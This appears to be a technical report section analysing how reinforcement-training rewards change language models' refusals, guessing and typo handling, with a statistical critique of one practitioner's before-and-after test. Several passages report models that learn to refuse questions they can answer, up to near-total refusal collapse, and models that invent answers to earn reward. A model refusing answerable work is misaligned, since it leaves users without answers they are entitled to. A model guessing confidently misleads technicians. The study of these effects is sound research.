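If every misspelled code in the training data comes with an interval, the model may learn to answer whenever a code is misspelled, and give an interval for CRNAE-530. The factory could check this by fine-tuning four versions of the same model: on clean answers only, with added refusals, with added typos, and with both. The refusals used to train the last version should include some for misspelled unknown codes. Testing all four versions on PMUP-417, CRANE-530, CRNAE-530 and many other codes of each kind would show whether typo training weakens refusal and whether the added refusals prevent it.

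## What does reinforcement training do to refusal and to typo handling?

Reinforcement training that rewards only right answers tends to make a model abstain less. Rewarding abstention or penalising wrong answers can reverse this, but it can also make the model refuse questions it could answer. None of the studies described here reports how reinforcement training affects typo handling.

### Why rewarding right answers encourages guessing

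Suppose the factory gives its model 1 point for a right interval and 0 for any other reply. A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing never has a lower average score than abstaining. Benchmarks that grade only accuracy give developers the same incentive to favor guessing, but here the reward trains the model directly.

In GRPO, which compares replies to the same prompt, the *advantage* of reply i is

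Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s,

where rᵢ is its reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model writes eight replies about PUMP-417. Three say "90 days", four give other intervals, and one says "I don't know". The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each right reply has an advantage of +1.29 and each of the other five has −0.77. "I don't know" loses exactly as much as an invented interval.

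If none of the eight replies is right, they all earn 0, so none is above the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. This reward therefore discourages "I don't know" on questions the model sometimes gets right, and never encourages it on questions the model always gets wrong.

### Groups without contrast

The factory can add unknown items to the training questions and give 1 point for abstaining on them and 0 for any interval. This works only if the model sometimes abstains. If it abstains with probability q, the chance that all n replies in a group earn the same reward is

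qⁿ + (1 − q)ⁿ.

| How often the model abstains on unknown items | No contrast, four replies | No contrast, eight replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 92% |
| 10% | 66% | 43% |
| 60% | 16% | 2% |

With four replies per question, a model that abstains 1% of the time learns from about 39 of 1,000 unknown items, while a model that abstains 60% of the time learns from about 845. The factory could therefore teach some refusals by supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement training. Using more replies per question also helps but takes more computation.

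Some training systems discard groups without contrast and draw new ones. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove that this doesn't increase the expected learning signal per reply written. Each training step gets more groups with contrast, but the model has to write proportionally more replies to produce them.

### The hallucination tax

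Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how reinforcement training affects refusal. They trained four open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems using *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), an older reinforcement method that doesn't compare replies within a group. Every question ended with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. Only correct answers earned a point.

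All four models refused unanswerable questions less often after reinforcement training. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the unanswerable problems in a test called UMWP before training and 8% afterwards.

Shi and colleagues then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, on which only "I don't know" earned the point. They had another model, o3-mini, write the unanswerable problems, for example by deleting a necessary condition or making it vague. In each cell of the next table, the first figure is for standard training and the second is for a separate run with the 10% mix.

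| Model | Refused, unanswerable mathematics (UMWP) | Refused, unanswerable factual questions (SelfAware) | Accuracy, answerable mathematics (MATH-500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% / 81% | 1% / 94% | 70% / 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% / 85% | 9% / 99% | 72% / 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% / 79% | 1% / 70% | 43% / 40% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% / 4% | 16% / 35% | 70% / 70% |

The mix lowered scores on some other tests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 85% instead of 90% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On 40 problems from a 2023 competition, the four models' scores fell by 3 to 10 points.

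The smallest model barely changed on unanswerable mathematics. When 30% of the training problems were unanswerable, however, its average refusal rate across the three unanswerable tests rose to about 90%. One possible reason is that the model almost never abstained at first, and PPO can't reward an abstention that the model doesn't write. More unanswerable problems give it more chances to write one.

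Shi and colleagues don't report false refusals separately, so the 5 points lost on GSM8K could be refusals, wrong answers or both. The 99% on SelfAware is also hard to interpret, because they used only unanswerable questions from SelfAware and all their answerable questions were mathematical. A model that refused every factual question would have scored even higher. Some of the training data may also have encouraged false refusals. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's rewritten problems and judged 13% of them faulty, and a faulty rewrite may still be answerable.

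### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested refusal on a much wider range of questions. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, and answerable ones to detect false refusals. Some of the unanswerable questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise, or concern events after the model's training. Others are subjective, unclear about what the user wants, or missing necessary information. The researchers made three of the datasets by removing the context from mathematics and science problems.

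A small model, Llama 3.1 (8B), judges whether each reply abstains. A caveat or a clarifying question can count as abstention, as can "I don't know". The judge is only 88% accurate. It is also given a label saying whether the question calls for abstention, which could bias its verdict towards that label, despite a warning that the label may be wrong. Large differences between models are therefore more reliable than small ones.

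The 20 models date from 2024 and early 2025. Qwen 2.5 (32B) had the highest average abstention recall, at 71%, followed by GPT-4o at 69%. Size made little difference. The Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters scored 66%, 64% and 68%. Most models had high abstention precision on most datasets, so false refusals were a smaller problem than missed refusals.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a series of models with published versions from each stage of training. Each version starts from the one before, so these tests provide the benchmark's most direct evidence about reinforcement training.

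| Stage | Abstention recall, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Abstention recall, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (Llama 3.1) | 44% | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 43% | 65% | 57% | 70% |
| After preference training (DPO) | 53% | 74% | 67% | 79% |
| After reinforcement training | 51% | 75% | 66% | 79% |

Reinforcement training lowered recall by 2 points in the small model and 1 point in the large one. Both drops are in the expected direction, but they are small given that the judge gets one reply in eight wrong. The gains from the earlier stages may be partly due to Tülu's training data, which included examples from the same source as some of the test questions.

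Kirichenko and colleagues found a much larger drop, 24 points on average, in two models trained to reason at length before answering.

| Original model | Reasoning version | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 66% → 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 (32B) | s1.1 (32B) | 71% → 43% |

This drop, which people sometimes cite as an effect of reinforcement training, is only indirect evidence of what reinforcement does, because both reasoning versions learned by supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by other models. The drop does show that training on long reasoning can weaken refusal.

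Giving s1.1 more room to reason raised its accuracy, but its abstention recall stayed flat or fell. The written reasoning often expressed uncertainty and then ended in a definite answer. A system prompt that described when to abstain raised recall in both ordinary and reasoning models, without much loss of precision.

### Later reasoning models

Newer models show the same weakness. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares reasoning and ordinary chat versions of six models, including Qwen3 and Olmo-3.1. The reasoning versions were worse at abstaining relative to how well they answered. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement training either, because at least one of the six, a DeepSeek distillation, was trained on written reasoning.

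*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five reasoning models on the kind of unanswerable mathematics problems that Shi and colleagues had used. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, but they did so on only 17% to 54% of the problems. When they failed, they sometimes invented an answer and sometimes kept reasoning until they reached the length limit.

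The models' internal activations often seemed to reflect whether a problem was answerable. By the end of the reasoning, a simple classifier trained on these activations could usually tell answerable from unanswerable problems with over 80% accuracy. Liu and colleagues used such a classifier to intervene during reasoning and encourage the model to abstain. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B then abstained on 61% of unanswerable problems instead of 17%, and its accuracy on answerable ones fell only from 62% to 61%. Across the five models, accuracy on answerable problems fell by at most 2.5 points, so the method probably caused few false refusals. The method requires no further training of the language model, but the factory would need access to the model's internal activations.

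### Three rewards instead of two

Mohamadi and colleagues found that their models ignored penalties stated in the prompt, so they recommended applying the penalty during training. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *TruthRL*, using GRPO with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

With this reward, GRPO encourages abstaining when a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions. If R replies are right and W are wrong in a group of G, the mean reward is (R − W)/G. An abstention earns 0, so it is above the mean exactly when wrong answers outnumber right ones. In the earlier group of eight replies about PUMP-417, with three right and four wrong, GRPO would slightly encourage "I don't know". If the model learned to give the correct answer, "90 days", in five replies out of eight, GRPO would discourage "I don't know".

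Wei and colleagues compared this with a reward that gave −1 to abstentions as well as wrong answers. The next table averages results over four sets of factual questions that the models answered from memory.

| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | None | 32% | 53% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Two rewards | 37% | 63% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | TruthRL | 31% | 21% | 49% |
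| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | None | 23% | 61% | 16% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | Two rewards | 29% | 71% | 1% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | TruthRL | 19% | 13% | 69% |

TruthRL removed most of the wrong answers. But per hundred questions, Llama gave about 6 fewer right answers with TruthRL than with two-reward training, and Qwen gave about 10 fewer. Some of the lost right answers may have been lucky guesses, which the factory wouldn't want.

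A later retest gives a clearer measure of TruthRL's false refusals. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, trained three models with TruthRL and tested them on three sets of factual questions. On average, about 16% of the trained models' abstentions were false refusals, meaning that the starting model had answered those questions correctly.

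Zhang and colleagues also trained the same models for accuracy alone and used a separate classifier to withhold answers that were probably wrong. They set the classifier's threshold so that this system answered as many questions as TruthRL. On average, 26.0% of the system's answers were wrong, compared with 27.4% of TruthRL's. The difference is small, and TruthRL did better in 10 of the 27 comparisons. The main advantage of the separate classifier is that the factory could change the threshold without retraining the model.

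Changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining is a less reliable way to control how often the model abstains. In one test by Wei and colleagues, where the model could consult documents, it abstained on 15% of questions when the reward was −0.5, 24% when it was 0 and 34% when it was 0.5. But when Zhang and colleagues tried the same three rewards, the share of questions answered varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings.

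UCPO, a successor to TruthRL with rewards that change during training, did worse in the retest, with 32% of its answers wrong. It could also make a model far too cautious. On one set of questions, Qwen 2.5 (7B) answered about 11% correctly after UCPO and 30% after TruthRL. The UCPO version attempted only 15% of the questions, so false refusals probably account for most of the difference.

### When penalties lead to blanket refusal

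In the worst case, penalizing wrong answers trains a model to refuse nearly everything. Che and colleagues showed this with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −k for a wrong answer. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions, chosen so that answering all of them would lose points on average. The model began each reply with a token that meant either "answer" or "refuse".

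The researchers tracked 500 questions that the model could answer. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from nearly 100% to less than 1%. When forced to answer, it still got 94% to 97% right, so it had stopped answering without losing the knowledge. In a control run that removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 100%.

The hard questions taught the model to refuse in general, including on the easy ones. Once it almost always refused, it wrote too few answers for the reward to correct this, because groups of replies that are nearly all abstentions offer little contrast. Training systems often add a term that keeps the model close to its earlier version, but Che and colleagues prove that the usual form of this term also weakens when the model almost always refuses. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as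 quickly and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

The factory can estimate this risk beforehand. Suppose a share u of its training questions concern unknown items and the model is right about a share a of the known ones. If it always answers, its average reward is

(1 − u)(a − k(1 − a)) − ku.

With 10% unknown items, a penalty of 1 and 95% accuracy, the average is +0.71. But if the model hasn't learned the register and picks one of the four intervals at random, its accuracy is 25% and the average is −0.55. The factory should therefore teach the intervals first and penalise errors afterwards. A penalty of 9 makes the average negative even at 95% accuracy. A negative average doesn't guarantee a collapse, which also depends on how strongly training on one question affects the others.

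GRPO can also change the effect of the penalty that the factory chose. Suppose three of four replies abstain and one gives an answer. The answer's advantage is +√3 if it is right and −√3 if it is wrong. The size of the penalty makes no difference because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. When answers are this rare, a penalty of 9 works like a penalty of 1, so the model learns to answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, although the factory wanted 90%. TruthRL avoids this because its penalty is 1. Other versions of GRPO avoid it by leaving out the division.

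Rewarding abstention has a similar risk. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a model on school mathematics problems, giving it b points for "I don't know", r points for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. An attempt earns p × r on average, where p is the probability that it succeeds, so "I don't know" earns more when b is above p × r. When the reward for "I don't know" was high enough, every run ended with the model answering at most 20% of the problems. Since the model got 70% of its attempts right before training, this implies false refusals on roughly half of all the problems or more. No run collapsed this way when an attempt initially earned more on average than "I don't know".

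### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Another remedy removes abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence c, and the system withholds answers with low confidence only after training. Che and colleagues used the reward

2Y + 1 − (Y − c)²,

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The last part is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome. If an answer has probability q of being right, the expected reward is highest when c = q, so the model gains nothing by exaggerating its confidence.

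The term 2Y is necessary because without it a model could get a higher reward by answering wrong on purpose. An answer that is 40% likely to be right, given with a confidence of 0.4, would earn 1 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.76 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 1. With the term, the first answer earns 1.56 on average and the second still earns 1.

The results were much better than with the penalty. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, training raised the share of easy questions the system answered from 47% to about 80%, and overall accuracy from 43% to 69%. The system still withheld answers to about a fifth of the easy questions, and since the model could answer more than 90% of these, most of the withheld answers were false refusals. With the larger model, the system answered 98% of the easy questions, but again in only one run.

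In these experiments, a small classifier estimated the model's confidence from its internal activations. The researchers didn't test confidence that the model states in words. For the factory, the method would also share the weakness of any confidence threshold, since the model may be no more confident about PMUP-417 than about CRANE-530.

### Short and long answers

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on short and long answers with a variant of GRPO. For short answers, the reward was 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a refusal, 0 for a wrong answer and −0.2 for a reply in the wrong format. A guess that is more than 10% likely to be right therefore has a higher expected reward than a refusal. The training questions included unanswerable mathematics problems.

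The next table shows the main short-answer results for Qwen3-4B.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable factual questions (SelfAware), refused | 54% | 97% |
| Unanswerable mathematics, refused | 6% | 74% |
| TriviaQA, right | 34% | 45% |
| TriviaQA, wrong | 66% | 29% |
| SimpleQA, right | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| SimpleQA, wrong | 71% | 13% |

On TriviaQA, the model gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones. On SimpleQA, which was far too hard for it, it gave about a third fewer right answers. That was a drop of only 0.9 per hundred questions, while its wrong answers fell by 58 per hundred. Wang and colleagues don't report a false-refusal rate. The other model, MiMo-7B, learned to refuse first. Its wrong answers on TriviaQA fell sharply in the first 40 training steps, and its accuracy didn't rise much until after that.

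For long answers, a judge split each reply into claims and gave a point only if all of them were supported, with deductions for bad formatting and thin content. On FactScore, a test of long factual answers, the share of Qwen3-4B's claims that were correct rose from 29% to 76%, while the average number of claims per answer fell from about 17 to 8. The share of fully correct replies rose from 5% to 44%, but this overstates the improvement because a refusal contains no claims and counts as fully correct. The model refused about 30% of the questions. The study doesn't report how many of those it could have answered, so the false-refusal rate could be anywhere between 0 and about 30%.

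These refusals may depend on the wording of the prompt. In a separate experiment, half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" if a question had no answer. When the researchers left this instruction out of the test prompts, the model refused none of the unanswerable questions. Shi and colleagues used a similar instruction in every prompt, so their high refusal rates may not carry over to prompts without it. The factory should keep the same instruction in the deployed model's prompt and also test the model without it.

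### Reinforcement training and typos

These refusal results don't show how reinforcement training affects typo handling. A model that abstains less may answer questions about PMUP-417 more often, but it could give the interval for PUMP-902 instead of PUMP-417. None of the false-refusal figures above is specific to misspelled questions, so they don't show whether a model trained to refuse unknown items refuses misspelled codes more often than correctly spelled ones.

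Two earlier results don't isolate the effect of reinforcement training. GPT-5.4 lost more accuracy to typos with reasoning on than with it off, but that compares two settings of one trained model. In FailSafeQA, the DeepSeek distillations improved typo handling in some cases and worsened it in others, but they resulted from supervised training. To measure the effect of reinforcement training, the factory has to ask the same model about PMUP-417 and other misspelled codes immediately before and after it, and count wrong intervals separately from refusals.

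The factory can also include misspelled codes in the reinforcement training, with the same reward as for clean codes. But if the model reads a misspelled code correctly only 1% of the time and otherwise gets no reward, about 92% of groups of eight replies will have no differences in reward to learn from. In that case, it would be better to start with supervised examples of misspelled codes.

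## What did one before-and-after test show, and how many test items does such a claim need?

One practitioner measured refusal and typo handling in the same model before and after reinforcement training. Both scores rose, but the test probably had only about 15 questions of each kind, too few to establish either gain by itself.

*Why SFT learned the words but GRPO learned the rules* (Leung, 2026) describes teaching one company's equipment tags to Phi-4, an open model with 14 billion parameters. It is a May 2026 blog post about an internal assistant, and outsiders can't check the results because Leung has not released the data, the code or the model's replies.

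The tags are short, such as SPS for the supply air static pressure setpoint. Public documents on building controls use long descriptive names, and Phi-4's pretraining data presumably included many such documents. Leung first tried looking up rows of the tag table and adding them to the prompt. This worked for direct lookups but failed on paraphrases and partial matches.

### Training and results

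Leung fine-tuned Phi-4 for about three passes over some 5,000 synthetic examples of seven types. The model could then recite the table, but it still failed in three ways. It invented names such as "SupplyAirStaticPressureSetpoint" when a question described equipment without using the word "tag". It usually gave a tag from a related family when a question asked about equipment outside the table. It reverted to the long English-style names when a question contained a typo or was ambiguous.

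Leung then ran GRPO for a quarter of a pass, with four replies per prompt, a low learning rate and a strong penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model. The reward depended on the kind of question.

| Kind of question | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Give the tag for a description | +1.0 | −0.8 |
| Give the description for a tag | +0.7, or +0.3 if partly right | −0.5 |
| Physical or virtual? | +0.6, plus a bonus for sound reasoning | −0.4 |
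| Unknown tag | +1.0 for refusing | −1.0 for naming a real tag |
| Typo | +1.2 for recovery | −0.5 |

Replies also lost 0.2 for hedging and gained 0.1 each for good format and brevity. Scores on a held-out test rose as follows.

| Phi-4 | Unknown tags refused | Typos recovered | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 60% | 40% | 67.8% |
| After SFT and GRPO | 86.7% | 60% | 83.3% |

Leung argues that more supervised data would not have fixed these failures, because the SFT loss doesn't penalize a fluent answer from the wrong vocabulary. But Leung reports no run with more refusals or typos in the supervised data, and adding refusals has made other models refuse far more often, as in R-Tuning. The test therefore doesn't show that GRPO was necessary.

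Another result makes the role of GRPO less certain. A version labelled "SFT+DPO" also refused 86.7% of unknown tags and scored 82.2% overall. Leung writes that the DPO training started from the GRPO model, but the label suggests it started from the SFT model. If it started from the SFT model, DPO raised refusals just as much without GRPO. Otherwise, DPO kept the gain in refusals but did not raise the overall score.

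Leung also fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on the same data through a commercial service, and it scored only 20%. Leung attributes the low score to the service having no way to express the preferences in the reward function. That can't be the main reason, since Phi-4 scored 67.8% after supervised training alone, also without the reward function. A mistake in the prompt format or the settings seems at least as likely.

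### Opposite rewards for similar-looking tags

The rewards for unknown tags and typos pull in opposite directions when the model can't tell which of the two it has received. Let q be the probability that an odd tag is a typo of a known one. Assume that

- refusing a typo counts as a wrong reply and costs 0.5,
- the model always finds the intended tag when it tries, and
- the bonuses for format and brevity are the same for both replies.

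The first assumption fits Leung's note that the reward favours "correcting, not refusing", but the post doesn't give the exact rule. The expected rewards are then

answering: 1.2q − (1 − q) = 2.2q − 1,

refusing: −0.5q + (1 − q) = 1 − 1.5q.

Answering has a higher expected reward than refusing when 3.7q > 2, where q is the probability that the item is a typo. This means q must be above about 54%. If refusing a typo carried no penalty, the threshold would be 62.5%.

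The second assumption is generous, since the trained model recovered only 60% of the typos in the test. If the model finds the intended tag with probability s and otherwise loses 0.5 on a typo, the threshold becomes

q > 2 / (2 + 1.7s).

It rises to 66% for s = 0.6 and to 75% for s = 0.4. A model that reads typos poorly should therefore refuse more odd tags, and training it to read typos better should make it answer more of those tags, including some unknown ones.

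A threshold of 54% is low for a factory where an invented service interval does more harm than a refusal. With perfect recovery, raising the threshold to 90% would require increasing the penalty for answering about an unknown tag from 1 to 14.3. The factory could also lower the reward for recovery.

The calculation assumes that training maximises the average reward, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can cancel the sizes of the rewards. Leung sees this as an advantage because the exact scale of the rewards matters less. The post also credits the gains to the particular reward values, and the cancelling makes that claim harder to support. Leung calls the reward for unknown tags asymmetric, although +1 and −1 are equal in size, and reports no run with different values.

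The code that identifies the intended tag may also reward mistakes. It uses edit distance, and short tags can be one edit away from several others. If the nearest tag in the table isn't the one the question's writer meant, the model gets 1.2 points for a confident error.

### The penalty on hedging

Leung gives two reasons, both reasonable, for taking 0.2 points off replies such as "I think it might be…". Hedging hid failures when Leung evaluated the SFT model, and a model that sees a typo should recover and answer.

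But the penalty applies whether or not the doubt is justified. If it is simply added to the other rewards, the model loses 0.8 points for a wrong tag stated flatly and 1.0 for a wrong tag with a caveat. Leung argues that the hedged reply is worse than a confident wrong answer. For the factory's technicians, the hedged reply is better because the caveat gives them a reason to check.

The penalty could also discourage useful replies to typos, such as "I take that to mean PUMP-417: 90 days". Leung doesn't list the phrases that the reward code treats as hedging, so it's unclear whether they cover such replies.

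The factory could make the adjustment depend on whether the answer is right. If it took 0.2 points off a hedged right answer and added 0.2 to a hedged wrong one, a caveat would raise the expected score when the answer is less than 50% likely to be right. With 0.02 off and 0.18 added, that threshold would be 90%. A wrong answer would still score far less than a right one.

### Could the gains be due to chance?

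Leung doesn't state how many questions the test had, but the percentages suggest 90. The post's five overall scores of 67.8%, 83.3%, 82.2%, 58.9% and 20% match 61, 75, 74, 53 and 18 right answers out of 90, and no smaller test fits all five. The post mentions six kinds of test question, so an equal split would give 15 of each. Then 60% would be 9 of 15, 86.7% would be 13 of 15 and 40% would be 6 of 15. These counts are inferred, and a test with 180 questions, 30 of each kind, would fit equally well.

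The next table uses the inferred counts for 90 questions. The ranges are 95% intervals. The last column gives the p-value from *Fisher's exact test*, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two models were equally good.

| Questions | After SFT | After GRPO | Change in points | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown tags | 9/15 (36–80%) | 13/15 (62–96%) | +27 (−5 to +53) | 0.21 |
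| Typos | 6/15 (20–64%) | 9/15 (36–80%) | +20 (−14 to +49) | 0.47 |
| All | 61/90 (58–77%) | 75/90 (74–90%) | +16 (+3 to +28) | 0.02 |

The overall gain is significant by the usual standard of p < 0.05, but neither of the two separate gains is. With 30 questions of each kind and the same percentages, p would be about 0.04 for unknown tags and 0.20 for typos. Leung calls the gain on unknown tags the most important result in the post, but whether it is significant depends on how many questions of each kind the test had, which the post doesn't report.

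The overall gain doesn't show how much the model improved on unknown tags or typos. By the inferred counts, GRPO added 14 right answers, with 4 on unknown tags, 3 on typos and 7 across the other four kinds of question. That is hard to reconcile with Leung's remarks that three of those four kinds were near 100% for most models and that unknown tags and typos improved most. If the three easy kinds had been at 100% throughout, the fourth would have risen from 1 of 15 to 8 of 15, a larger gain than on unknown tags or typos. So this model may have scored lower on the easy kinds than most models did, or the six groups may differ in size.

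The intervals for single scores in the table are *Wilson intervals*. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends these or Bayesian intervals for small tests. The more common method adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which gives a range of 69% to 104% for a score of 13 out of 15, and a zero-width range for a perfect score. In simulations with 100 questions, the common method's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

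Bowyer and colleagues also point out that Fisher's test is too cautious when there are few questions. Their Bayesian alternative starts by assuming that every accuracy from 0 to 100% is equally likely, then computes the probability that one model is truly better. Using the inferred counts, the probability that GRPO improved the model is about 94% for unknown tags and 86% for typos. Both gains are therefore more likely real than not, but their sizes are very uncertain.

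These calculations concern how the models would do on similar questions in general. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, calls this *generalized accuracy* and distinguishes it from *benchmark accuracy*, which is accuracy on the test's own questions. If a model always gives the same replies, its benchmark accuracy is known exactly, so the difference between 13 and 9 has no statistical uncertainty. The factory usually needs the generalized figure, since its technicians will make typos that aren't in the test.

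### Comparing the same questions

All of Leung's models answered the same questions, so a paired comparison was possible. For replies that are either right or wrong, the usual choice is the exact *McNemar test*, which is included in the free software library described in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026). It counts only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If training fixes b replies and breaks c others, the test gives the probability of a split at least that uneven if each of the b + c changes were equally likely to be a fix or a break.

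If GRPO fixed 4 of the unknown tags and broke none, p is 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. If it fixed 5 and broke 1, p is 0.22. The test needs at least six changes to give a p-value below 0.05. The SFT model got 6 unknown tags wrong on the inferred counts, so only a perfect score after GRPO would have been significant.

With 30 questions of each kind, fixing 8 replies and breaking none would give a p-value of 0.008, and fixing 10 and breaking 2 would give 0.04. Both cases raise the total of right answers by 8, so a report should also include the numbers of fixed and broken replies. Those numbers also show whether training only added right answers or also broke some earlier ones.

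*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired comparisons because some questions are harder than others for every model. Comparing replies to the same question removes much of this variation without extra testing.

Several misspellings of one tag don't count as separate questions, since a model that has learned the tag well may read all of them. If each tag has m misspellings and the correlation between their results is ρ, then n questions are worth about

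n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With five misspellings of each of 18 tags and a correlation of 0.5, 90 questions are worth only 30. Miller found that allowing for such groups more than tripled the standard error on one reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles paraphrases of a question by resampling whole questions rather than individual paraphrases. The factory can likewise resample whole tags.

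### How many questions are enough?

A test has 80% *power* for a given gain if it would detect a real gain of that size four times out of five. When each model answers its own set of questions, detecting Leung's gains with 80% power at p < 0.05 takes about 42 unknown tags and 97 typos per model. Fisher's test is more conservative and requires about 50 unknown tags and 107 typos per model.

A paired test usually needs fewer. Let g be the share of questions that training fixes, l the share that it breaks, and δ = g − l the gain. If each model gives one fixed reply per question, Miller's formula for the number of questions becomes

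n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (g + l − δ²) / δ².

| Gain | Separate questions, per model | Same questions, none broken | Same questions, 5% broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown tags, 60% to 86.7% | 42 | 22 | 33 |
| Typos, 40% to 60% | 97 | 32 | 51 |

The formula is approximate, and the exact McNemar test requires somewhat more questions when the numbers are this small. The factory also shouldn't plan for gains as large as Leung's. Halving the gain roughly quadruples the number of questions needed, so a few hundred of each kind is a safer target.

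Testing many categories makes a lucky result more likely. With six independent categories and no real change in any of them, the chance that at least one shows p < 0.05 can be as high as 26%. *Holm's method* corrects for this by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/6 ≈ 0.008, the next smallest with 0.05/5, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Leung's unknown-tag result would fail this correction even with 30 questions per category, unless a paired test showed that GRPO had turned no correct answers into wrong ones. To reach 80% power at the 0.008 threshold, the unpaired test needs about 65 unknown tags and 150 typos per model.

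If the factory names refusal and typo recovery as its two main outcomes before training, it has to correct for only two tests. But the correction should cover every comparison the factory makes, including those it doesn't publish. Chandrahas applied Holm's method to all 36 comparisons among nine models on MMLU's 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between models ranked next to each other were not significant.

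### One training run is not enough

Adding test questions doesn't reduce the luck involved in training. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned the same model three times on the same Greek data, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting values of the added weights and the order of the examples. The three versions scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on a test of 1,000 questions, and 56.2%, 35.6% and 54.0% on the logic questions. The range on the logic questions was 20.6 points, slightly more than Leung's 20-point gain on typos.

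Other studies found much less variation. *WinDOM* (2026), a paper on finding buttons and other elements on a screen, reports that three GRPO runs from one SFT model differed by at most 0.9 points on its main test. In *SD-Search* (2026), where models answer questions using a search engine, the standard deviation of scores across seeds was about 1 point or less on tests with over 3,000 questions, and 2 to 3 points on a test with 125 questions.

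These results may not conflict, because the *WinDOM* runs shared a starting model, whereas the Greek runs repeated the supervised stage. To learn whether GRPO generally helps, the factory should train several SFT models with different seeds and compare each one before and after applying GRPO. Three to five pairs will show whether the gain recurs, but won't give a precise estimate.

Replies can also vary when the same model takes the same test twice. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, gave nine models mathematics tests of 30 to 40 questions, repeating each test 20 times. Scores often varied by more than 10 points. They also retested published models that had gained from reinforcement training. OpenRS's reported gains of 10 to 15% over its starting model were not significant on retesting. The researchers recommend at least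 ten runs for tests this small.

Lowering the model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how much its replies vary, makes the results more repeatable but can change the score, so Miller advises against doing it just to reduce noise. The factory should test at the temperature it will use in deployment, ask each question several times and average each question's results before comparing models.

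Such a claim also needs a control for the extra training. Kirouane and Petrocheilos added reinforcement training after their supervised stage and wrote down their predictions beforehand. The share of replies without the requested answer line fell from 24% to 2.5%. That share hardly changed in a control run with random rewards, so the reward caused the improvement. Leung has no such control for Phi-4.

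### What Leung's report leaves out

The typo score doesn't separate wrong answers from false refusals. The inferred counts are 9 failures on 15 typos before GRPO and 6 afterwards. The model became much safer if it mostly invented names before training and mostly refused afterwards, but more dangerous, despite its higher score, if it mostly refused before and mostly gave wrong tags afterwards. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government evaluators, recommends measuring the components of an ability separately. For the factory, this means publishing the counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions for each kind of query, before and after training.

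Leung reports no test items with misspelled unknown tags, the equivalent of CRNAE-530, and the reward table has no separate entry for them. The model may therefore have learned to correct such tags to real ones. The post also gives no example of a typo question, so the typos may have been in the tags or in the surrounding words.

The untrained Phi-4's scores are also missing, and another result suggests that they matter. Leung ran the same GRPO recipe on Phi-4 without supervised training first, and the model scored 58.9%. A quarter of a pass through the training data at a very low learning rate can hardly have taught it a private table of tags, so it may have answered many questions by elimination, by refusing or from general knowledge. The untrained model might have scored nearly as well. Without the untrained model's scores, it is unclear whether SFT raised or lowered the refusal rate before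 GRPO raised it to 86.7%.

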